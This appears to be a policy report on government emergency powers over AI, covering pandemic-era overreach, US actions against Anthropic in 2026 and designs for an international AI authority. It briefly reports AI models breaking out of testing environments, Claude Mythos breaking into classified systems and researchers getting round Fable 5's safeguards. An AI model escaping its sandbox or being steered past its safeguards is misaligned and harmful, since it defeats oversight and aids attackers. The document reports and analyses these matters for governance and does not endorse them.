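Overreach was common, even in democracies. Moderate or major violations occurred in 101 countries, 35 of them democracies, including Belgium and the United States. Ninety-eight governments placed major limits on the media at some point, and 39 seriously restricted their legislatures.

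Most of the countries with major violations were not democracies, however, and the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 within about a year. Many governments evidently gave up some of the powers they had taken. But the data end in June 2021, when many measures still had no end date, so they cannot show how much of the overreach lasted. Lockdowns also disrupted almost every voter's daily life, so voters had good reason to want them lifted. Few voters would notice a rule that let officials monitor data centres, so public pressure to end it would probably be weaker.

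Courts made a large difference in some countries, but only where governments obeyed their rulings. In Lesotho, the prime minister dissolved parliament, the High Court ruled this illegal, and the country's score fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Judges in Malawi struck down a lockdown that had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary detention and in May 2021 orchestrated a purge of the judges who had issued them.

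*COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of research on the pandemic, cites a finding that countries with a stronger rule of law and more democratic elections had a lower risk of democratic backsliding. Strong checks can also hinder an emergency response. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that courts sometimes forced governments to withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus.

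The abuses do not seem to have made people much safer. In the 2020 data, researchers found no relationship between violations and reported deaths from Covid-19. This is weak evidence, because a government that censors journalists may also hide deaths, but it does not support leaders who defended the abuses as necessary to save lives.

### How much liberty people will trade for safety

Governments can take powers more easily when the public is frightened. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. At the start, 77 per cent of respondents said they were willing to sacrifice civil liberties, with national figures ranging from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China.

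To test whether fear caused this willingness, the researchers first used changes in local death rates, which made people more worried in some weeks and regions than in others. A one-standard-deviation rise in health worries, a fairly large change, increased people's willingness to give up their own rights by 10.5 percentage points and their willingness to sacrifice a free press by 17.4 points.

They also ran an experiment in seven countries. They showed a randomly chosen half of the respondents what would happen if the virus spread unchecked, including photographs of overwhelmed hospitals. The extra worry this caused made people 16 points more willing to sacrifice their own rights and 13.8 points more willing to relax democratic procedures. People in the control group would support a policy of tracking everyone only if it saved at least 55 lives. Worry lowered that threshold by about 14 lives.

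People with less money or education, and Black Americans, were less willing than better-off respondents to give up rights. A leader who relies on average support for a measure could therefore miss strong opposition among the people most exposed to abuse.

Constitutional objections may create little public pressure on governments during an emergency, according to *Support for Constitutional Rights During Crisis* (Chilton, Cope and colleagues, 2023). The researchers told some respondents that experts considered pandemic policies unconstitutional. This information had the most effect in Israel, but in China it increased support for several of the policies.

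These studies measured reactions to a disease that was killing people. A warning about a future AI system would probably frighten people less, but a major AI-assisted attack might frighten them as much. The surveys suggest that after such an attack, voters alone would be a poor safeguard against government overreach.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government took several measures against the dangers of AI, or in the name of national security, without declaring a general AI emergency. The first was aimed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had a $200 million contract with the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful use".

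On 27 February, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Four days later, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. His department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

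Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

The two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation made under one law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. On 25 September the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. It found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not to punish the company for its views.

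On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

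A government may choose its suppliers, and a military has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order in combat. But the department could have ended the contract without calling the company a security risk. Its action also shows that a state can use a security law to weaken a limit on surveillance, which is the opposite of what most supporters of AI regulation want.

### Voluntary reviews after Claude Mythos

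In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In Persuasion, the campaigner Andrea Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours.

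The official response was mild. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the window at 90 days. The president cited only his general constitutional and legal authority, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

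The formal limits are clear, but officials keep a good deal of discretion. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The government also helps developers choose which partners get early access, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. The order also gives no one a right they could enforce in court. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that officials could use such a role against companies in conflict with the administration.

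Within weeks, informal pressure went further than the text. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Export controls on two models

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, a version of its newest model with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

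The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

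The legal basis was doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, yet applied it to all foreigners. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, which normally means handing over something like source code, but a person who types a question into Fable sees only the answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's case more plausible, since some answers might contain controlled technical information. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it.

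The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code.

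Anthropic has an interest in this dispute, but the order was poorly suited even to the danger Sacks described. An American criminal could use the same method as a foreign one, and the ban shut out foreign employees who might have helped repair the safeguards. The undersecretary responsible later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

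The decision was difficult to appeal because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. A week later, 18 days after imposing the controls, Commerce withdrew them in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

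By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused more harmless requests. On the day the controls ended, the company also promised to give the government more access to its models before release. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but a company that has just lost its best product for 18 days may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

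President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States would call AI "super intelligence", The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* reports. On 4 October he announced a new "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. A presidential task force can coordinate agencies, but it cannot give companies binding orders unless a law already allows it. A company would have little to appeal against until an agency acted on the task force's advice.

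### The European Commission's powers

The European Union wrote its powers into law before using them. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

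The Act also requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. Before restricting a model, the Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. Providers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Anthropic had no comparable chance to respond before it shut down Fable.

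These protections may make the Commission too slow in a real emergency, and it has had the powers for only four months. The AI Act also has a large gap, because it does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon could not happen in the same way in Europe. If so, the Act is not the main reason, given that exclusion.

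### Do vague terms hand governments a weapon?

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that terms such as "catastrophic risk" are so vague that a government could use them against any developer it dislikes. The Covid-19 pandemic offers some evidence for this concern. Laos banned information that could cause "misunderstanding" or "panic", which effectively forced the press to repeat the government's position. Zimbabwe made false reporting about the virus a crime and then used the law against its critics.

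The Anthropic case is a closer test because the same official applied two differently worded laws to the same conduct. The law before the California court concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, and Judge Lin ruled that it did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. The law before the Washington court concerns "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter.

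Different judges might have disagreed anyway, but the majority attributed the difference to the wording. The National Law Review warns that the broader law could now apply to any supplier that can update its software or cut off a customer who does not pay. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

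So vague wording can be dangerous, but that is not a reason for countries to avoid laws on catastrophic AI risk, because neither of these laws was about AI safety. Officials used old powers over procurement, and then over exports, that they would have had even if nobody had proposed an AI law. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private orders to single companies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) makes a similar point, and accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

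A law can define catastrophic risk fairly precisely. California's 2025 law on frontier AI limits the term to certain kinds of incident, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. People can still disagree about whether a model creates such a risk, but a court can check their claims against the definition.

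Precise wording is not enough, however. The export rule that Commerce cited was narrow, but officials stretched it to cover people of every nationality. They could because the letter was private, took effect at once and was hard to challenge. The NSA's test for powerful models may be very precise, but developers are not allowed to see the threshold, so they cannot easily contest it.

### Signs of a bounded measure

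A justified measure may lack one of these signs, for instance because officials must keep a software flaw secret until engineers fix it. But a measure that lacks most of them is probably abusive, or could easily become so.

- It has a sunset clause, and the official who uses the power cannot renew it alone.
- The government tells the developer what the danger is and what would remove it.
- The same rule applies to every developer whose models have the same dangerous ability.
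- The restriction fits the danger. A ban on foreigners does little about a flaw that anyone can exploit.
- An independent court can suspend the measure quickly, and the government obeys when it loses.
- Officials do not use the measure to obtain something unrelated to the danger, such as permission to use AI for mass surveillance.

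## Choosing what an international AI authority should do

An international AI authority could do as little as publish reports on the risks, or as much as run the world's only laboratory for the most advanced AI. The main alternative to public authority is to leave safety to AI companies. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments.

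### Six functions, from least to most power

1. *Assessing evidence.* Scientists report what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm, which makes governments less likely to overlook a danger or spend years disputing it. Governments could abuse the process by softening a finding that embarrasses them, or by exaggerating one to justify a crackdown. The United Nations already has a panel of 40 researchers, which published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, as Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, reports.
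2. *Setting standards.* Experts write common rules for testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting accidents. Developers who follow good rules are less likely to release a dangerous system by mistake. But the rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply, or they could serve political ends. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover content about the "subversion of state power", notes the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A global safety standard with similar wording would spread censorship.
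3. *Certifying states.* The authority checks whether a country regulates AI properly, as in a standards body that Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed, and other members may refuse to trade in AI with countries that fail. Developers then gain less by moving to a country with weak laws. Powerful members could also use certification to shut out a rival or a poor country on a pretext.
4. *Verifying compliance.* Inspectors or instruments confirm that members keep their promises, so each government has less reason to race ahead for fear that others are cheating. Inspectors might steal commercial or military secrets. If they also monitor what people do with AI, they have the beginnings of a surveillance system.
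5. *Ordering a halt.* The authority can make a developer stop training a model or withdraw it, which could stop a disaster that has already begun. An official could also use this power to ruin a company or force concessions from it. One American letter was enough to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.
6. *Running the only permitted laboratory.* One institution builds the strongest AI and everybody else must stop. Competitors can no longer push each other into launching unsafe systems. But anyone who captured the laboratory would control the most powerful AI in the world, and nobody else would have anything comparable to resist with.

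### Four bodies with separate tasks

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four bodies and says existing organisations could take on some of it. Several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues describe would assess evidence as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does, but with much less research to draw on. A recent IPCC assessment used 14,000 scientific papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 countries, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was still sparse in 2023. Broad membership would make the commission more legitimate but could make agreement harder. Ho and colleagues suspect that smaller, less official panels may keep up with AI better.

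An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from asking governments to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to inspecting large data centres. Countries sometimes adopt international standards voluntarily. Many states outside the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, follow its rules because they see them as in their own interest. But the organisation would struggle to decide which AI systems to cover, because a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later.

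The third body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that lack it, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. It could offer access as a reward to countries that accept safety rules. But it would be hard to spread the benefits of general-purpose models without spreading the dangers. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models. The project might draw safety experts away from the companies that most need them, and the companies might refuse access for fear that someone would copy their models.

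Ho and colleagues do not give any of these bodies an explicit power to order a halt, although the governance organisation might issue licences or control access to chips. Dividing the work is also a safeguard, because scientists who cannot punish anyone have less reason to exaggerate a danger, and officials who enforce the rules cannot shape the evidence to suit themselves. Ho and colleagues also suggest that the collaborative could absorb the safety project. That might save money, but an institution that builds powerful models would then judge the safety of its own work.

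### A single permitted laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the most powerful institution, a laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. They argue that testing finished models is too late, because a system could become dangerous during training. Member states would therefore ban training runs outside the laboratory that exceed a computing limit. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations, and says cloud companies could enforce it because they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Members would also deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. Anyone could still develop narrow AI for particular tasks.

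The laboratory would start with models about as capable as existing ones and look for provably safe designs. It would move on to more capable models only if it succeeded. Its first products would probably be scientific and medical discoveries, which all members would share.

This would reduce the danger of a race more than any of the weaker functions, since members would have no legal competitor to beat. It would also heavily restrict the people who worked there. They would undergo strict background checks, have their private lives monitored, and work in separate groups that could not see each other's research. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not work on similar projects after leaving. Unless the rules protected whistleblowers, a scientist who discovered that the director was planning a coup would risk prison by warning the public.

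Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrecy on this scale is possible, because the American army employed up to 130,000 people on the project while hiding its purpose. But Soviet spies inside the project passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow in 1945, and a thief could use a stolen AI model much sooner than a stolen bomb design.

The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its proposal. Better algorithms would let people build dangerous models with less computing power, so members would have to keep lowering the limit. A single research centre might also make slower progress on safety than many competing ones. The paper therefore considers a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder for one group to capture but would give thieves more targets. It also suggests letting many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the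 most sensitive research, which would require most members to trust a laboratory that their scientists could not enter.

### Stopping superintelligence altogether

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence worldwide until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI. They want a worldwide agreement because they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

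An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would begin with the United States and China and could later add other states with power over AI development. Keeping the council small would make it easier to change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, and the United States and China would each also gather their own intelligence on the other. The coalition would offer other countries security and access to permitted AI, use sanctions and visa bans to pressure those that refused, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

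Besides limiting the computing power developers may use for training, the agreement would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The ban would restrict what individual scientists may study, and according to the paper, it may eventually cover more fields. A government could easily stretch it to silence researchers it disliked.

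Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but believe the present course creates more. That may be true if the race would otherwise leave one government or company with overwhelming power. But while the council has only two members, no other country can vote to stop them if they agree to misuse it.

The paper also sets out a staged version, which starts from present conditions and builds towards the full agreement. Members could see how the council used small powers before giving it larger ones. But chips may spread and become harder to track in the meantime. The paper concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

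Andrea Miotti, who helped write the MAGIC proposal, now campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. In Persuasion he calls a ban the only solution because he sees no technical way to control such a system. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A retiring member of the House of Lords with long experience of nuclear policy, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the threat to nuclear war.

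A ban without an official laboratory gives a would-be dictator no such laboratory to capture, but someone must still decide which systems are too close to superintelligence. The Existential Risk Observatory's *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes leaving that decision to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, once AI came too close to loss of control, each member country would halt unsafe training within its own borders, and no world body would give orders to companies.

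A TIME article about the treaty suggests exempting any model whose developer can show that the risk of losing control is below 0.002 per cent a year, a limit taken from nuclear reactors. If 100 models each carried this risk independently, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 0.2 per cent a year and nearly 10 per cent over 50 years. More seriously, nobody knows how to measure so small a probability for an AI system. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a superintelligent AI has no such record. Regulators who applied the limit strictly would probably have to ban every advanced general model.

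A narrower approach is to forbid AI from ever doing particular things. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.

### Lessons from nuclear weapons and disease

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that countries have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. Ahmet Üzümcü led the organisation that verifies the ban on chemical weapons.

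The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) are very different models for an AI agency. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites to account for uranium and plutonium. The WHO mostly gathers evidence, gives advice and coordinates help, and it cannot order a country to close a laboratory. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore need much more power than one modelled on the WHO.

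Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) objected to the nuclear comparison because there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, whereas it cited calculations that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could destroy the conditions for human life. Anthropic's Mythos model has since provided strong evidence that AI can help hackers, but not that it could end human life. The evidence therefore supports powers to test and restrict models with proven dangerous abilities more than it supports a world monopoly.

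*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that is closer to the public health model. The agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments train regulators, and give governments a place to share information about serious risks. It would not license every model. Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, would start with a coalition of willing states, scientists, civil society groups and companies so that the United States and China could not block the agency.

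An agency without the United States and China could do useful work, because its tests of widely available models would help everyone. But it could not stop the most dangerous projects, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

### Duties that states may already have

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even if nobody knows how large that risk is. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle and human rights law together. The precautionary principle holds that governments should not postpone action against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and covers any threat to human existence. Human rights law requires states to protect life as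 well as refrain from killing.

The argument depends heavily on the legal status of the precautionary principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning is still disputed. A similar duty may have other legal bases. Just Security describes an arguable obligation on states to exercise care when they let people develop or use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in their territory.

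Even if such duties exist, they don't specify which policies would satisfy them. A government might claim to meet them with a licensing law, strict liability for accidents or a complete ban. No international court could order a foreign company to stop a training run within days, and a state that wanted to sue another would first have to find a court with jurisdiction over both.

Silja Vöneky, a law professor at Freiburg, accepts the duty but still wants a treaty. She points out in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that high-risk AI, unlike other high-risk technologies, has no treaty of its own. States also haven't settled whether a company, its government or both should pay when a model causes deaths abroad. Koh and Walton (2026) similarly say in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that international legal work is urgently needed in response to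 technology executives' warnings.

Existing law is therefore a poor substitute for an authority, but it could help to limit one. The human rights treaties that protect life also protect privacy and free expression. A government that cites its duty to protect life should have to show that its AI controls respect those other rights.

### A network instead of one authority

The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex" to emerge, a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority in charge. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, the IPCC, development banks, funds and coalitions of cities. For AI, different institutions would build scientific understanding, set standards, share the benefits and protect collective security.

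Such a network can work on several problems at once, with different members for each. Every country might join a scientific panel, while a few countries with advanced AI agree on security rules. The network can also start with voluntary agreements, without waiting for a treaty. It also makes tyranny less likely, because nobody can capture the whole system by capturing one organisation.

The same arrangement leaves gaps and duplicated work, and a country that dislikes one institution can set up a rival. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* criticizes existing frameworks for being too narrow, excluding countries, lacking enforcement or combining these faults. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD official, describes a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026 at which many members insisted that the Council not intrude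 on other UN agencies. A network can manage slow problems despite this overlap, but somebody must have clear authority to act if a dangerous model is spreading.

### The case against a global regulator

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, calls the idea of a world authority "both unwise and unlikely to work" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023).

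Thierer argues that it is unlikely to work because governments will not give up abilities that their rivals are developing. In March 2023, when campaigners called for a six-month pause on the largest models, the British government published a plan to speed up the growth of AI. States may also sign an agreement and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly built them on a massive scale. The world's nuclear arsenal has fallen from more than 63,000 weapons to fewer than 14,000, but Thierer says nobody can tell how much of the success of nuclear control is due to treaties and how much to the high cost of bombs, a natural barrier that software lacks.

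He thinks a global regulator is unwise mainly because it would need mass surveillance. Officials would have to watch scientists constantly, since the same research can have good and bad uses. Many scientists would then avoid valuable work for fear of losing their secrets or displeasing the officials. He prefers constant communication between countries, informal rules, professional ethics and agreements among small groups of states.

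Much of this criticism is aimed at Bostrom's surveillance system. It is weaker against the agency that Chesterman and Hall propose, which would not license every model or wait for every country to join. Thierer himself wants international bodies to coordinate national policies and accepts that some restrictions on autonomous weapons may be necessary.

The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, so his example of Soviet cheating is as much an argument for inspections as against treaties. Adding inspections is not easy, though, and Ho and colleagues cite the same treaty as a case where countries tried and failed to agree on verification.

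AI is also easier to monitor than his point about software suggests. Scher and colleagues note that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But this advantage may not last. According to research that Ho and colleagues cite, the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more people could afford to build it.

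Thierer's prediction about politics has held up well so far, since no binding agreement limits how powerful a model the United States or China may build. But opinion may be shifting. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have called for an international agency to oversee frontier AI. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis.

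### Which functions need central power

The table compares the six functions. Its setup times are rough estimates based on earlier institutions, and they assume that the main governments have already agreed to act. The UN's scientific panel published its first assessment about ten months after the General Assembly created it. Governments founded the International Energy Agency in November 1974, 13 months after the Arab oil embargo began. IPS Journal cites the agency's founding as proof that governments can move quickly when they want to. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

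| Function | Decision-maker | Power over companies | Power over persons | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Independent scientists | None | None | Under 1 year |
| Set standards | Experts and national regulators | None until a state makes the standards law | None directly | About 1 year for a small group |
| Certify states | Reviewers from member states | Indirect, through loss of foreign markets | None directly | 1 to 3 years |
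| Verify compliance | Inspectors under agreed rules | Access to data centres and records | Questioning of staff | 2 to 4 years |
| Order a halt | A council or a delegated official | Can stop training or withdraw a model | Users lose access, and national courts may punish those who disobey | Months for a few states, years for a global treaty |
| Run the only laboratory | A board of member states | Ends all other advanced development | Secrecy laws, monitoring of staff and limits on later jobs | Probably 5 years or more |

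Assessing evidence needs no central power, and several independent panels would be better than one. If a government forced one panel to hide a danger, another could expose it. Standards need some coordination, because test results and accident reports are hard to compare when every country uses different definitions. But an expert body can publish common definitions and leave each parliament to decide whether to make them law. Certification requires states to share criteria and findings, and each state can then decide whether to trade with a country that fails to meet the criteria.

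Verification needs binding rules on access, but not necessarily a powerful central inspectorate. Vöneky points to the Antarctic Treaty, whose members let each other inspect their research stations unannounced because they share the aim of keeping the continent peaceful. Mutual inspections could work for large data centres too, although smaller states would probably need to share an inspection team because they have few experts of their own.

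National regulators can order most halts to dangerous AI projects, as the European Commission can within the EU. They are not enough when a government refuses to stop a dangerous project on its own territory, or when several governments will each stop only if the others stop at the same time. A central body should then be able to decide that the danger has crossed an agreed threshold and require member states to act. National authorities would give the order to the company under their own laws and courts, so the central body would need no police force or direct power over individuals.

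The case for a monopoly laboratory is much weaker. A verified halt would remove most of the pressure to race without giving one institution control of the most powerful AI. A monopoly would be more attractive if the world needed superintelligence urgently, or if a halt could not last long enough for safety research to succeed. Even then, several laboratories under different governments would carry less risk of a coup than a single one.

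A central power to require a halt is useful only if the authority can decide to use it before the danger spreads. A stolen or released model can reach thousands of computers within hours, so a council that takes months to agree would act too late.

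## How an international body can decide in hours or days

Governments usually take a year or more to found an international body, and about as long to change its rules. Once the body exists, it can act within hours, but only if its founders gave it the power to do so. Its speed in an emergency therefore depends mostly on rules set beforehand, such as how many votes an order needs and what happens in a tie.

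### Founding a body

States negotiated one of the fastest treaties on a technological danger after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Government experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in less than four weeks that summer. States adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later.

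The negotiators had some advantages. The IAEA already existed and had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. The convention also required little of its members. After an accident, a state must "forthwith" notify any country that may be physically affected and tell the IAEA what happened, when and where. Reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons is optional.

The convention also needed the consent of only three states to take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not taken effect.

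For AI, governments could copy the 1986 approach by starting with a narrow duty to report dangerous incidents and letting it take effect among the first few states that agree. They should probably replace "forthwith" with a deadline in hours, because a government that wants to hide an accident can always say it is still investigating.

### Changing the rules without a new treaty

An AI authority would need to update its rules often, for example to lower a limit on training compute as algorithms improve. International shipping rules were once hard to update. Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, a change took effect only after two-thirds of member governments had formally accepted it. Governments agreed on six sets of changes between 1966 and 1973, and none ever took effect.

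The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every member that does not object before a deadline. Two-thirds of the governments voting can adopt a technical change. It counts as accepted after a period of at least a year unless objections come from more than a third of members, or from members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The change takes effect six months later. Governments used this procedure to adopt a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the code took effect in July 2004. In exceptional circumstances they can now cut the one-year wait to six months.

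The WHO uses an opt-out for changes to its International Health Regulations. A change takes effect 12 months after the WHO notifies its members, except in countries that reject it within the first 10 months. One country's rejection does not delay the others. But the most important countries can opt out, as the United States did in July 2025 when it rejected the 2024 amendments. An AI rule with the same opt-out could therefore miss the American and Chinese companies it most needed to cover.

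The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, doesn't let members opt out of what it calls adjustments. Members can adopt an adjustment, such as a faster phase-out of a chemical, by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developed countries voting and a majority of the developing ones. The new timetable binds all members six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. Proposals also need six months' notice before the vote, so the process takes at least a year.

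States probably tolerate this because the power is narrow. A vote can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could work the same way. It would fix which kinds of danger it covers and how to measure them, and a large majority could later lower a compute limit or a capability threshold (the measured level of ability at which a duty begins). This seems more useful for AI than an opt-out, although powerful states would be harder to persuade to sign. Neither approach would help against a model that was already spreading.

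### Acting in an emergency

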